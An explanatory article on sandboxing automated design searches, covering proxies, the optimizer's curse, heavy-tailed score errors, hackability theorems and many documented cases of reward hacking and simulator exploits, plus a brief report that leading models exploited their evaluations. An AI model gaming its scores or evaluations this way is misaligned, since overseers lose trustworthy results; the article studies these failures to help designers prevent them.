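# Sandboxing AI systems that search for new designs

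## How a search for new designs works and what a sandbox does

In automated design search, a computer program produces many designs, tests each one, and builds further designs from those that tested best. This procedure is called a search process, and each design it proposes is a candidate. Candidates can be pieces of code, circuits, robot bodies, molecules or control policies (a policy is the rule by which a machine picks its next action). *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) lists antennas that NASA flew in space and electronic circuits good enough to patent among the products of such searches. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), a search found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a larger set than mathematicians had found before.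 Nobody had sketched these solutions in advance. They came from the design space, which is everything the search can propose, whether or not the people who built it thought of it.

That freedom lets a search propose candidates that score well only because of a mistake in the test, and others that can harm the machine they run on. People who run these searches therefore put candidates in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running candidate can read, change, use up or contact. A sandbox deals with only part of the problem, and seeing which part requires some knowledge of how the search works.

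### The loop

A search usually starts from something crude, such as a random design or a naive program. It generates candidates, runs them and scores each one. It then stores the candidates with good scores and varies them to generate the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score, which may be a simulator, a test program, a physical rig, a learned model or a person. The harness is the software that runs each candidate, passes it to the evaluator and records the result. The archive is the store of past candidates from which the search makes new ones.

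In the simplest version of the loop, the test returns only a score. A candidate that scored well by mistake therefore enters the archive just like one that scored well on merit, and the search makes descendants of both.

In evolutionary algorithms, these steps have names from biology. The genome is a description of the candidate, such as a list of limb lengths for a robot, and fitness is the candidate's score. Variation comes from mutation, a random change to the genome, and from crossover, which mixes the genomes of two parents. Selection favours the fitter parents.

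Reinforcement learning fits the same pattern, though it commonly revises one policy instead of breeding a population. The policy acts in an environment such as a game and collects a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as repeated trial-and-error experimentation on the task. Generating and varying are a single step here, and the archive may hold little more than the current policy and a record of recent experience.

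Both methods tend to finish with one winner, or with several that look alike. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best candidate of each kind. In Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites, the user picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height, weight and energy use. The features form a grid. The algorithm repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies and alters the design in it, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its features. The new design takes that cell if it is empty or holds a slower design. In the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for every feature value *z*, the search looks for the design *x* with the highest fitness *f(x)* among those where *d(x) = z*. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) reports that picking parents uniformly at random works surprisingly well. One likely reason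 is that a mediocre design in one cell can be the ancestor of an excellent one in another. Mouret and Clune cite evidence for this, though they call the data in their own paper preliminary. The grid also makes it easier for a wrongly scored design to survive, because it only has to beat the design in its own cell, not the best correctly scored design overall.

Program search with language models uses the model to generate variations. In FunSearch, a system by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the prompt contains two earlier programs from the archive, sorted by score, and the model writes the next version. The harness runs that version on a set of inputs. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limits or return invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores. The families of search methods also overlap. For example, AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can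 manage its archive with MAP-Elites or with "islands", subpopulations that evolve separately, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

The candidates in these systems can themselves be search programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve mostly wrote programs of this kind. Each program gets a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of mathematical objects, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. Heavy processor use is therefore normal for such a candidate and doesn't indicate that anything has gone wrong.

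### Two circles in a square

A toy problem from Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, shows the parts at work. The task is to place *N* circles of equal size in a square with sides of length 1 so that their common radius is as large as possible. The code has two regions. The search may rewrite one of them, a function that proposes the centres of the circles. The other is the harness, which stays fixed for the whole run. It rejects malformed output and then computes the largest radius that these centres allow:

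$$r = \min\Big(\min_i \{x_i,\; 1-x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-y_i\},\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Big)$$

The first term is the shortest distance from any centre to a wall. The second is half the distance between the two closest centres, which is the radius at which their circles touch. The smaller term is the limit, and the harness returns it as the score.

Suppose the first program for two circles puts their centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). The walls allow a radius of 0.25 and the gap between the centres allows about 0.354, so the score is 0.25. The language model then rewrites the function to move both centres inward along the diagonal, to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). The walls now allow 0.3 and the gap allows about 0.283, so the score rises to 0.283, and the search keeps the new version and builds on it. The best possible score is 1/(2 + √2), about 0.293, reached when the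 centres are at the points on the diagonal where the two limits are equal. A program that moves the centres too close together scores lower, so there is no reason to build on it.

The designers want the tightest arrangement that really fits, and the harness measures *r*, as calculated by a particular piece of code in the computer's rounded arithmetic. Here the measurement matches the goal almost perfectly, which is rare. The program is only supposed to return a list of centres, but unless something prevents it, it can also open files, start other processes, fill the memory and use the network like any other software running under the same account.

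Bérczi's harness computes the radius itself, so a program cannot overstate it. In a popular variant, still used as a test task in *EvoAlloc* (2026), the goal is to arrange 26 circles of differing sizes so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the harness has to check for overlaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that one open-source harness tolerates errors of up to a millionth and another up to a ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's tolerates none. Even in a problem this simple, the checking code determines what counts as fitting, so the same arrangement can be valid in one laboratory and invalid in another. The difference matters little here, because shrinking every radius by a millionth repairs any arrangement the loosest rule accepts. That takes at most 0.000026 off a total of about 2.636, which is less than the roughly 0.00012 by which the latest record listed in *ThetaEvolve*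 beat the previous one.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The radius *r* is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, make the same distinction between an experimenter's "ideal objective" and the "explicit incentives" in the algorithm. Designers can seldom do without proxies because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the true goal may occur too rarely for a search to learn from it, or may be too hard to put into code. Finding a good proxy is slow work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions.

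An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator, the harness or the environment. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared.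 Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race.

Training made point-scoring actions more likely, and the lagoon offered more points than the race did, so the episode can be explained without giving the boat a motive. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and observes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Rewards are potential-based if every position in the game has a fixed value Φ for how far along it is, and each move earns the boat Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the rewards around a closed circle then add up to zero, because the boat ends where it began. Targets that reappear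 break this condition because the boat can repeatedly return to the same spot with more points than it had before.

### The score and the sandbox

The boat read nothing it should not have read and damaged nothing outside the simulation, so even the strictest sandbox would not have made it go round the course. The score defines what counts as success, while the sandbox, which may be anything from a restricted process to a separate computer, determines what a running candidate can affect. Either can fail while the other works, as the circles show.

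Suppose the circle harness doesn't check that the list contains as many centres as the task requires. When the task is to place two circles, a program could return a single centre in the middle of the square and score a radius of 0.5, far above the true limit of 0.293. Even if the program ran in a perfect sandbox, this false result would enter the archive as the best design so far. The repair is to check the list's length in the harness, since better isolation would not prevent the error. Similar loopholes occur in real runs. Georgiev and colleagues mention checks that tested a condition at sample points when the mathematics required it everywhere.

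Suppose the harness is correct but the program is careless. The program returns the best possible centres for two circles, and the harness correctly scores them at 0.293. But while running, the program wrote every arrangement it tried to the disk until the disk was full, which crashed other jobs on the same machine. The score doesn't reflect this, because *r* depends only on the centres. The search then keeps the program and builds new ones from it, including the disk-filling code. Subtracting points would only penalise damage that somebody had thought to measure, and only after it had happened. A cap on disk space that the program cannot alter prevents the damage. The time and memory limits of Romera-Paredes and colleagues remove programs that exceed them from the search and also stop those programs from using up the machine's resources.

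Reading the code first can't realistically replace a sandbox, because a search produces too many programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from their model. Bérczi, working alone with AlphaEvolve, typically ran each search for 15 to 24 hours and collected more than 5,000 candidates. Nearly all of these programs run before anyone has looked at them.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases in a similar way, separating systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The two are not always clearly separate, because what a candidate can read may determine whether its score is meaningful. For example, another paper by Bérczi, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that measures how complicated a geometric object still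 is while a fixed procedure simplifies it step by step. A good function should fall as the object gets simpler. In the first few runs, some candidates used a count of the steps already taken, which Bérczi had inadvertently left in their input. A function that follows this count can fall as the procedure runs, whatever the state of the object. To fix this, Bérczi restricted the input to a fixed list of features of the object's present state, with no access to the history of the run, and added a test that identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

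## Why a wide search finds flaws that nobody listed

Bérczi's search found the stray step counter without being designed to look for it. A search can find flaws that nobody has thought of just by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best. A large batch is likely to contain a candidate that triggers some flaw, choosing by score favours candidates whose scores are too high, and copying the top scorers spreads whatever raised their scores. A simple formula for each effect shows how fast it grows.

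### The best score is partly error

Suppose a candidate's score *U* is the sum of its true value *V* and an error *X*. Across candidates, let *V* and *X* be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Someone who sees only the sum can't tell how it splits for one candidate, but on average it splits in proportion to the two variances:

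$$E[X \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_V^2}\,u$$

If errors in the scores vary as much as the candidates' true values, then on average half of a candidate's lead over the mean is error. The best of 100 candidates has an expected score about 3.55 standard deviations above the mean, of which about 1.8 is error. For the best of 10,000, the expected score is about 5.45 and the error about 2.7. The larger search is still worth running, because its winner's true value is higher by nearly one standard deviation. But if the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of the true values, four fifths of the lead is error.

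*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people choosing between investments or projects. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen option will be too high on average, because the choice favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors of one standard deviation. If all three are equally good, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, the chooser picks the best one 73 percent of the time, but the average overestimate is still 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). At a gap of three standard deviations it falls to 0.07, so the overestimate is largest when the options are nearly equal. This is common late in a search, when the leading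 candidates are often small variations on one design.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments, which in the example above means halving every score. This gives a more accurate forecast of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

Testing the winner again helps if the error is random noise, because each test has a new error and these errors average zero. But if the winner exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the second test returns the same wrong score as the first, and designs derived from the winner can inherit the exploit.

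### Rare but very large errors

If errors are normally distributed, an error of ten standard deviations is so unlikely that no practical search would find one. Errors caused by software bugs don't follow this distribution, and a single missing check can change a score by any amount.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, and everything else stays as before. A batch of 100 almost certainly contains no such candidate, and its winner has a true value of about 1.8. A batch of 100,000 contains about ten, and they outscore all the others. The larger search therefore picks the best of only ten candidates, and its winner is a worse design, with a true value of about 1.1 despite a score of about 22.

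Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

If the error is independent of the true value and has a tail of roughly this kind, and the true value has a much lighter one, then

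$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

When the error in a score has a heavy tail, candidates with extremely high scores are no better on average than candidates picked at random, because an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error and depends little on the true value. If the tails are light enough, the expected true value instead grows without limit as the score threshold rises, provided that true value has no ceiling. The 20-point bug lies between these cases. Its size is fixed, so a much larger search would eventually find good designs among the ones that trigger it. With a heavy tail, a larger search would keep finding rarer and bigger errors.

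Keeping the search close to its starting point doesn't necessarily help. People who train language models often subtract a penalty for straying from the original policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors some policy always combines an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty. To build one, leave the policy alone almost all the time, and with probability *c/t* produce an output whose error exceeds *t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average score, however large *t* is. The penalty is roughly

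$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

where *q(t)* is how often the original policy produces such outputs by itself. For a heavy tail, log(1/*q(t)*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as *t* grows. For a normal distribution it grows like *t*²/2, and the penalty rises instead. This proves that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training arrives at one depends on how the training proceeds.

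Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models, programs trained to score text as people would. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case, which suggests that errors in those models are light-tailed. This is weak evidence about simulators and scoring scripts. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, although an exploit can still reach the upper bound and tie with the best legitimate design. They also concede that their guarantee for light tails requires error and value to be independent, which seems to fail in practice.

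### Rare flaws turn up through repetition

If each candidate has a probability *p* of triggering a flaw, and candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 100,000, the search has a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen candidates has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. A search of 5,000 candidates, the scale of Bérczi's runs, would find it about 5 percent of the time, and a search of a million, the scale at which Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled, would almost always find it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, since 37 percent of searches with 100,000 candidates miss it when it is there.

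A real search makes new candidates from earlier ones, so they aren't independent. This can make exploits much easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs two particular changes, each of which appears in one candidate in 1,000. If both have to appear at once, the search needs about a million candidates. But if the first change alone raises the score a little, the search keeps a candidate that has it after about 1,000 tries, then finds the second change after trying about 1,000 of that candidate's descendants, for a total of about 2,000 tries.

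Dependence between candidates can also make a search less likely to find a flaw. If every design in the archive is far from the flaw, thousands of small variations on those designs may have almost no chance of reaching it, so 100,000 candidates may amount to far fewer independent attempts. The probability *p* may also differ between runs. Suppose half of all runs start in a region where *p* is 1 in 50,000 and half in a region where it is zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that a run of 100,000 finds the flaw is only 43 percent. Extending a run that began in the region where *p* is zero doesn't help, but starting again from somewhere else might.

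The formula is therefore better as a warning about scale than as a forecast. Nobody knows *p* for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

### Selection spreads what it finds

One exploit among thousands of candidates would do little harm if it stayed a single candidate, but the search copies high scorers. In a two-way tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score into the next generation, repeating this until the generation is full. Let *x* be the share of candidates that carry an exploit, and suppose the exploit always wins. An honest candidate gets a copy only when both draws are honest, which happens with probability (1 − *x*)². The honest share squares itself every generation, so after *t* generations the exploit's share is

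$$x_t = 1-(1-x)^{2^t}$$

The exploit grows from 0.1 percent of the population to about 3 percent after five generations, 64 percent after ten and 98 percent after twelve. Someone who inspects a random sample at generation five could easily miss it.

The formula assumes a very large population and perfect copying. A single new exploit can vanish if no tournament happens to draw it, and in a large population it dies out early about one time in five. Mutation also slows the spread. If copying breaks the exploit with probability *m*, its share at first roughly doubles, minus the copies lost to mutation, and then levels off at (1 − 2*m*)/(1 − *m*). With *m* at 20 percent, that is three quarters of the population. The exploit is certain to die out only if mutation breaks more than half of the copies.

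MAP-Elites spreads exploits more slowly because it keeps one design per cell and picks parents uniformly. In a grid with 1,000 occupied cells, a design that exploits a flaw is the parent of one in 1,000 new candidates on average, however high its score. The exploit spreads only if the design's descendants land in other cells and still use it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers might hope to avoid all this by choosing a score that can rise only when the true goal does, or at least never rises while the goal gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a score exists. Their setting is reinforcement learning with a finite number of situations and actions, and with rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Write *J₁(π)* for the total reward that policy *π* can expect under the true reward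 function and *J₂(π)* for the total under the proxy, with later rewards possibly discounted. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some *π* and *π′* for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if the proxy ranks some policy *π* above another policy *π′* and the true reward ranks *π* below *π′*. If they rank no two policies in opposite orders, the pair is unhackable.

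Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all policies in the same order, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value and so is useless as a guide. Apart from that exception, a proxy is hackable if its ranking differs from the true goal's in any way. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best score, or only policies that act almost without randomness.

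In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it alone, there are eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks one above another that the owner prefers, so it is safe. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

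The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, even though the rewards stay the same. One policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, which averages 0.5 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen, which gives 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The coin toss scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

The two measures in an unhackable pair must rank policies the same way because total reward varies in a straight line as policies are mixed. Such a pair has a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both. If the robot follows the best with probability *λ* and the worst otherwise, raising *λ* from 0 to 1 moves both measures steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture on the true reward, at *λ = α*, and one on the proxy, at *λ = β*. If *α* and *β*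 differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one measure and loses on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So *α* must equal *β* for every policy, which means the rankings agree. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that can't commit to a choice at the start, but it relies on the same straight-line property.

The result is more favorable for finite sets of policies. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward function has some safe proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. A search over programs of limited length also has a finite design space, so the analogy is encouraging. However, the proof builds the proxy from the true reward function, which designers usually cannot write down.

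The theorem concerns whether a bad trade exists, not whether a search will make it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts policies with a low score and a high true value, which a search for high scores would seldom find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what designers worry about, which is whether optimising left them worse off.

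### Lists of forbidden behaviour

If a safe score is hard to find, designers can instead list the bad outcomes and reject any candidate that produces them. Suppose a simulator has 100 flaws, each triggered by one candidate in 100,000, and the designers list 95 of them. A search of 100,000 candidates still has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one of the other five. The list makes exploits rarer and easier to trace, but it barely lowers the chance that the search finds one.

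Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, makes a similar point about side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. Writing every bad contingency into the fitness function is "often unrealistic, and at best tedious", because people rely on background knowledge that they never think to state.

Additions made after an exploit appears have the same limit. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, but some units regain their shields over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover and strike them again instead of finishing the fight. After the designers fixed this, training produced agents that broke the simulator.

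A list of what candidates may do avoids some of this guesswork. Bérczi's fixed list of permitted features excluded the step counter and anything else about the run's history that he hadn't thought of. A sandbox that blocks all network access works the same way, because nobody has to predict what a candidate might use the network for.

### Does stronger search find more exploits?

A search that tries more candidates has more chances to find any flaw those candidates can reach. A stronger search may also choose its candidates better, and it is less obvious whether that exposes more flaws. The best-known case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which one benchmark task rewards an agent for finding a character called the Oracle several levels down. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model which of two game messages looked more like progress, trained a reward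 function on its answers, and added that reward to the task's own. An agent trained on both rewards appeared to solve the task, on which earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40 percent, while the 2023 version of *Motif* gives about 30 percent.

The agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and then stay peacefully beside another monster until that monster appeared as the Oracle. The scoring code treated any character displayed as the Oracle as the real one. To fix this, Klissarov and colleagues counted success only while the agent wasn't hallucinating. On the corrected task, their method still found the real Oracle, though less often.

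Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick. An agent had to survive thousands of turns before the right monster appeared, and the language model's reward taught it to survive. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' speculation that this reward made the search more powerful, so that it reached rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search strength. Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the game so that the agent could eat any item it carried, because the standard version blocked most of them, and this makes it harder to compare their agents with previously published ones. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, an agent trained with the same method and language model learned to go down the dungeon and find the Oracle as intended. The largest of three language models led agents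 to the Oracle much more consistently than the two smaller ones, but Klissarov and colleagues don't say by which route.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) still uses the task as a test, while acknowledging that earlier work had solved it through reward hacking. A success rate on the original version therefore doesn't show whether an agent can reach the Oracle.

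Evidence from other settings is broadly consistent with this but doesn't establish a simple law. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that built faulty proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe training runs in which optimisation at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but further optimisation made the true reward suddenly collapse. Kwa and colleagues cite a similar decline measured in learned reward models.

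Recent collections of cases are less useful for estimating how often this happens. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and concluded that selection or optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has reported leading models exploiting their evaluations, but Ulurmak and Kurban caution that these reports are examples from particular tasks, not estimates of prevalence. Dharna and colleagues collected their 26 cases because they were surprising, so those cases are not estimates of prevalence either.

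A learned prior, meaning what a model has absorbed from earlier data about how to act, can also steer a search away from an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, first by imitating human players and then by learning from rewards. The reward code counted any item that appeared in the inventory as obtained, and a quirk of the game let items appear there without the agent having made them. Agents that started from a broad model of human play exploited this quirk and failed to progress to better tools. Agents that started from a model trained only on the first minutes of human games, when players make basic tools correctly, did not exploit it. The researchers attribute the difference to the narrower model's stronger habit of crafting properly. Once an agent could use real tools to earn larger rewards later, the false item lost it more reward than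 it gained, so the exploit no longer had the highest total score and selection worked against it.

This is one comparison, and the explanation is a hypothesis, but the comparison shows why the effect of a prior depends on what it makes likely. The Minecraft prior made genuine crafting more common than false crafting, whereas the language model's reward in NetHack led the agent to learn the survival skills that the exploit required.

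Narrowing the design space can even reduce *p* to zero. If candidates in the circle problem can return only a fixed number of coordinates, none can exploit a missing check on the length of the list, whether or not anybody knew the check was missing. The restriction also excludes every design that doesn't fit the format, including good ones that nobody has imagined.

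## Flaws in simulators and physical test equipment

The circle harness needs only a few lines of geometry to score a candidate. Scoring a robot body or walking gait requires a simulator, a program that calculates how the candidate would move. Simulators approximate the real world, and a candidate can score well by moving in a way that the simulator gets wrong.

### How a simulator goes wrong

A physics simulator doesn't follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces on every body, moves everything forward by a short time step *h*, and repeats. The simplest rule for doing this, Euler's method, treats speed and force as constant during each step. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same total energy forever, but Euler's method multiplies that energy at every step by

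$$1 + h^2\omega^2$$

where *ω* measures how fast the weight bounces. Suppose *h* is a hundredth of a second. A weight that takes about six seconds per bounce (*ω* = 1) gains about 1 percent in energy per second, which is easy to overlook. A weight that bounces about three times a second (*ω* = 20) has about fifty times its original energy after one second.

Contact between bodies causes similar trouble. A body moving at speed *v* travels a distance *vh* between steps, so it may already be that far below the floor when the simulator first registers a collision. Many simulators then push the body out with a force that grows with depth, as a stiff spring would. If the spring has stiffness *k*, the push can add energy of up to

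$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$$

A real floor would have slowed the body as it pressed in, absorbing at least as much energy as it returned. Doubling the time step quadruples the error.

Other flaws are missing rules or constraints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One search produced a lens system that met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed every atom at the same point. The physicists had checked their energy formula carefully, but it had no rule against this. After they patched it, the next search found a different violation of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

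A search can also exploit the limits of computer arithmetic. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some candidates produced a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect candidates appeared almost at once on a problem he had expected to take many generations.

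Programmers mostly test a simulator on the motions they expect, so the errors they miss tend to occur in unusual conditions. A search also tries unusual conditions, and an error that adds energy or wrongly returns zero can rank a candidate above every design that doesn't exploit an error. Exploits may also be easier to find than the intended solutions. For example, a tall block that falls over is much simpler to evolve than a coordinated gait.

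Even when the simulator and equipment have no flaw, a search can favor designs that are easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. The textbook solution steers with small corrections left and right, but many of their robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning was easier to find because it filled a very large part of the design space, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance that only a tiny part of the space provided. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots, so the easy solution was a good one in this case.

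### Energy from nowhere

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, published in 1994, have bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that control their joints. When Sims rewarded swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and moved through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which was accurate enough for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. When he rewarded jumping, a bug in the collision code threw creatures into the air if two of their body parts touched at the corners in a certain way. Once these flaws were fixed, the creatures evolved other, physically possible ways of moving.

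Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a longer time step for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

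The underlying mistake was to let a candidate's design determine how accurately the simulator tested it. A fixed time step would have prevented this, but it would have to be short enough to simulate the most demanding body accurately, which would make every other test slower than necessary.

### Surprises without a physics error

Sims's first attempt at walking went wrong even though the simulated physics was sound. A creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. When a tower topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by about the height at which that centre of mass started. A creature whose centre of mass starts 5 metres up can therefore average about half a metre per second over a ten-second test without any effort from its joints. Sims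 fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced long poles with heavy tops, which kicked off and fell head first so that the foot swung into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before, and only looking at the creatures revealed that none of them was jumping. Lehman and colleagues advise anyone who evolves designs in simulation to watch the results regularly.

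An unexpected result can also be legitimate. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from damage within two minutes by choosing from gaits prepared in simulation. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for each combination of foot-contact levels, measured as the share of time each foot touches the ground. They assumed the search would find no gait that kept all six feet off the ground, but it found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

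Nothing here needed repair, and a robot with damaged feet might need exactly this gait. The gait qualified for its cell because the test ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count. Ignoring the start of each test, which Sims had done to close a loophole, here helped to admit a solution that the researchers had thought impossible.

Dharna and colleagues describe a closely similar case from 2024 in a simulated humanoid. The benchmark usually ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff to see which gaits it had excluded. The humanoid immediately fell over and moved forward on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Batra's team used a method that combines reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search, so this kind of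 result isn't limited to evolutionary algorithms.

### Hide-and-seek

Two teams of agents that learn against each other can keep finding flaws for a long time, because each new trick gives the other team a reason to look for a response. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers by reinforcement learning in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The hiders earn 1 point when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers' reward is the reverse. Agents can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers can't move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

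In the first versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders picked up a piece of wall and kept running away with it indefinitely, using it as a screen. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The agents then developed tactics that the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes, and later the seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the floor to the shelter.

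A person standing on a box can't drag it along by walking forward, because each step pushes the box backward. In the simulator, an agent's movement command applies a force *F* to the agent whether or not it is standing on the ground. When an agent of mass *m* holds on to a box of mass *M* underneath it, the two accelerate together at *F*/(*m* + *M*), ignoring friction, and nothing is pushed the other way. Applying the force only when the agent touches the ground would remove the flaw.

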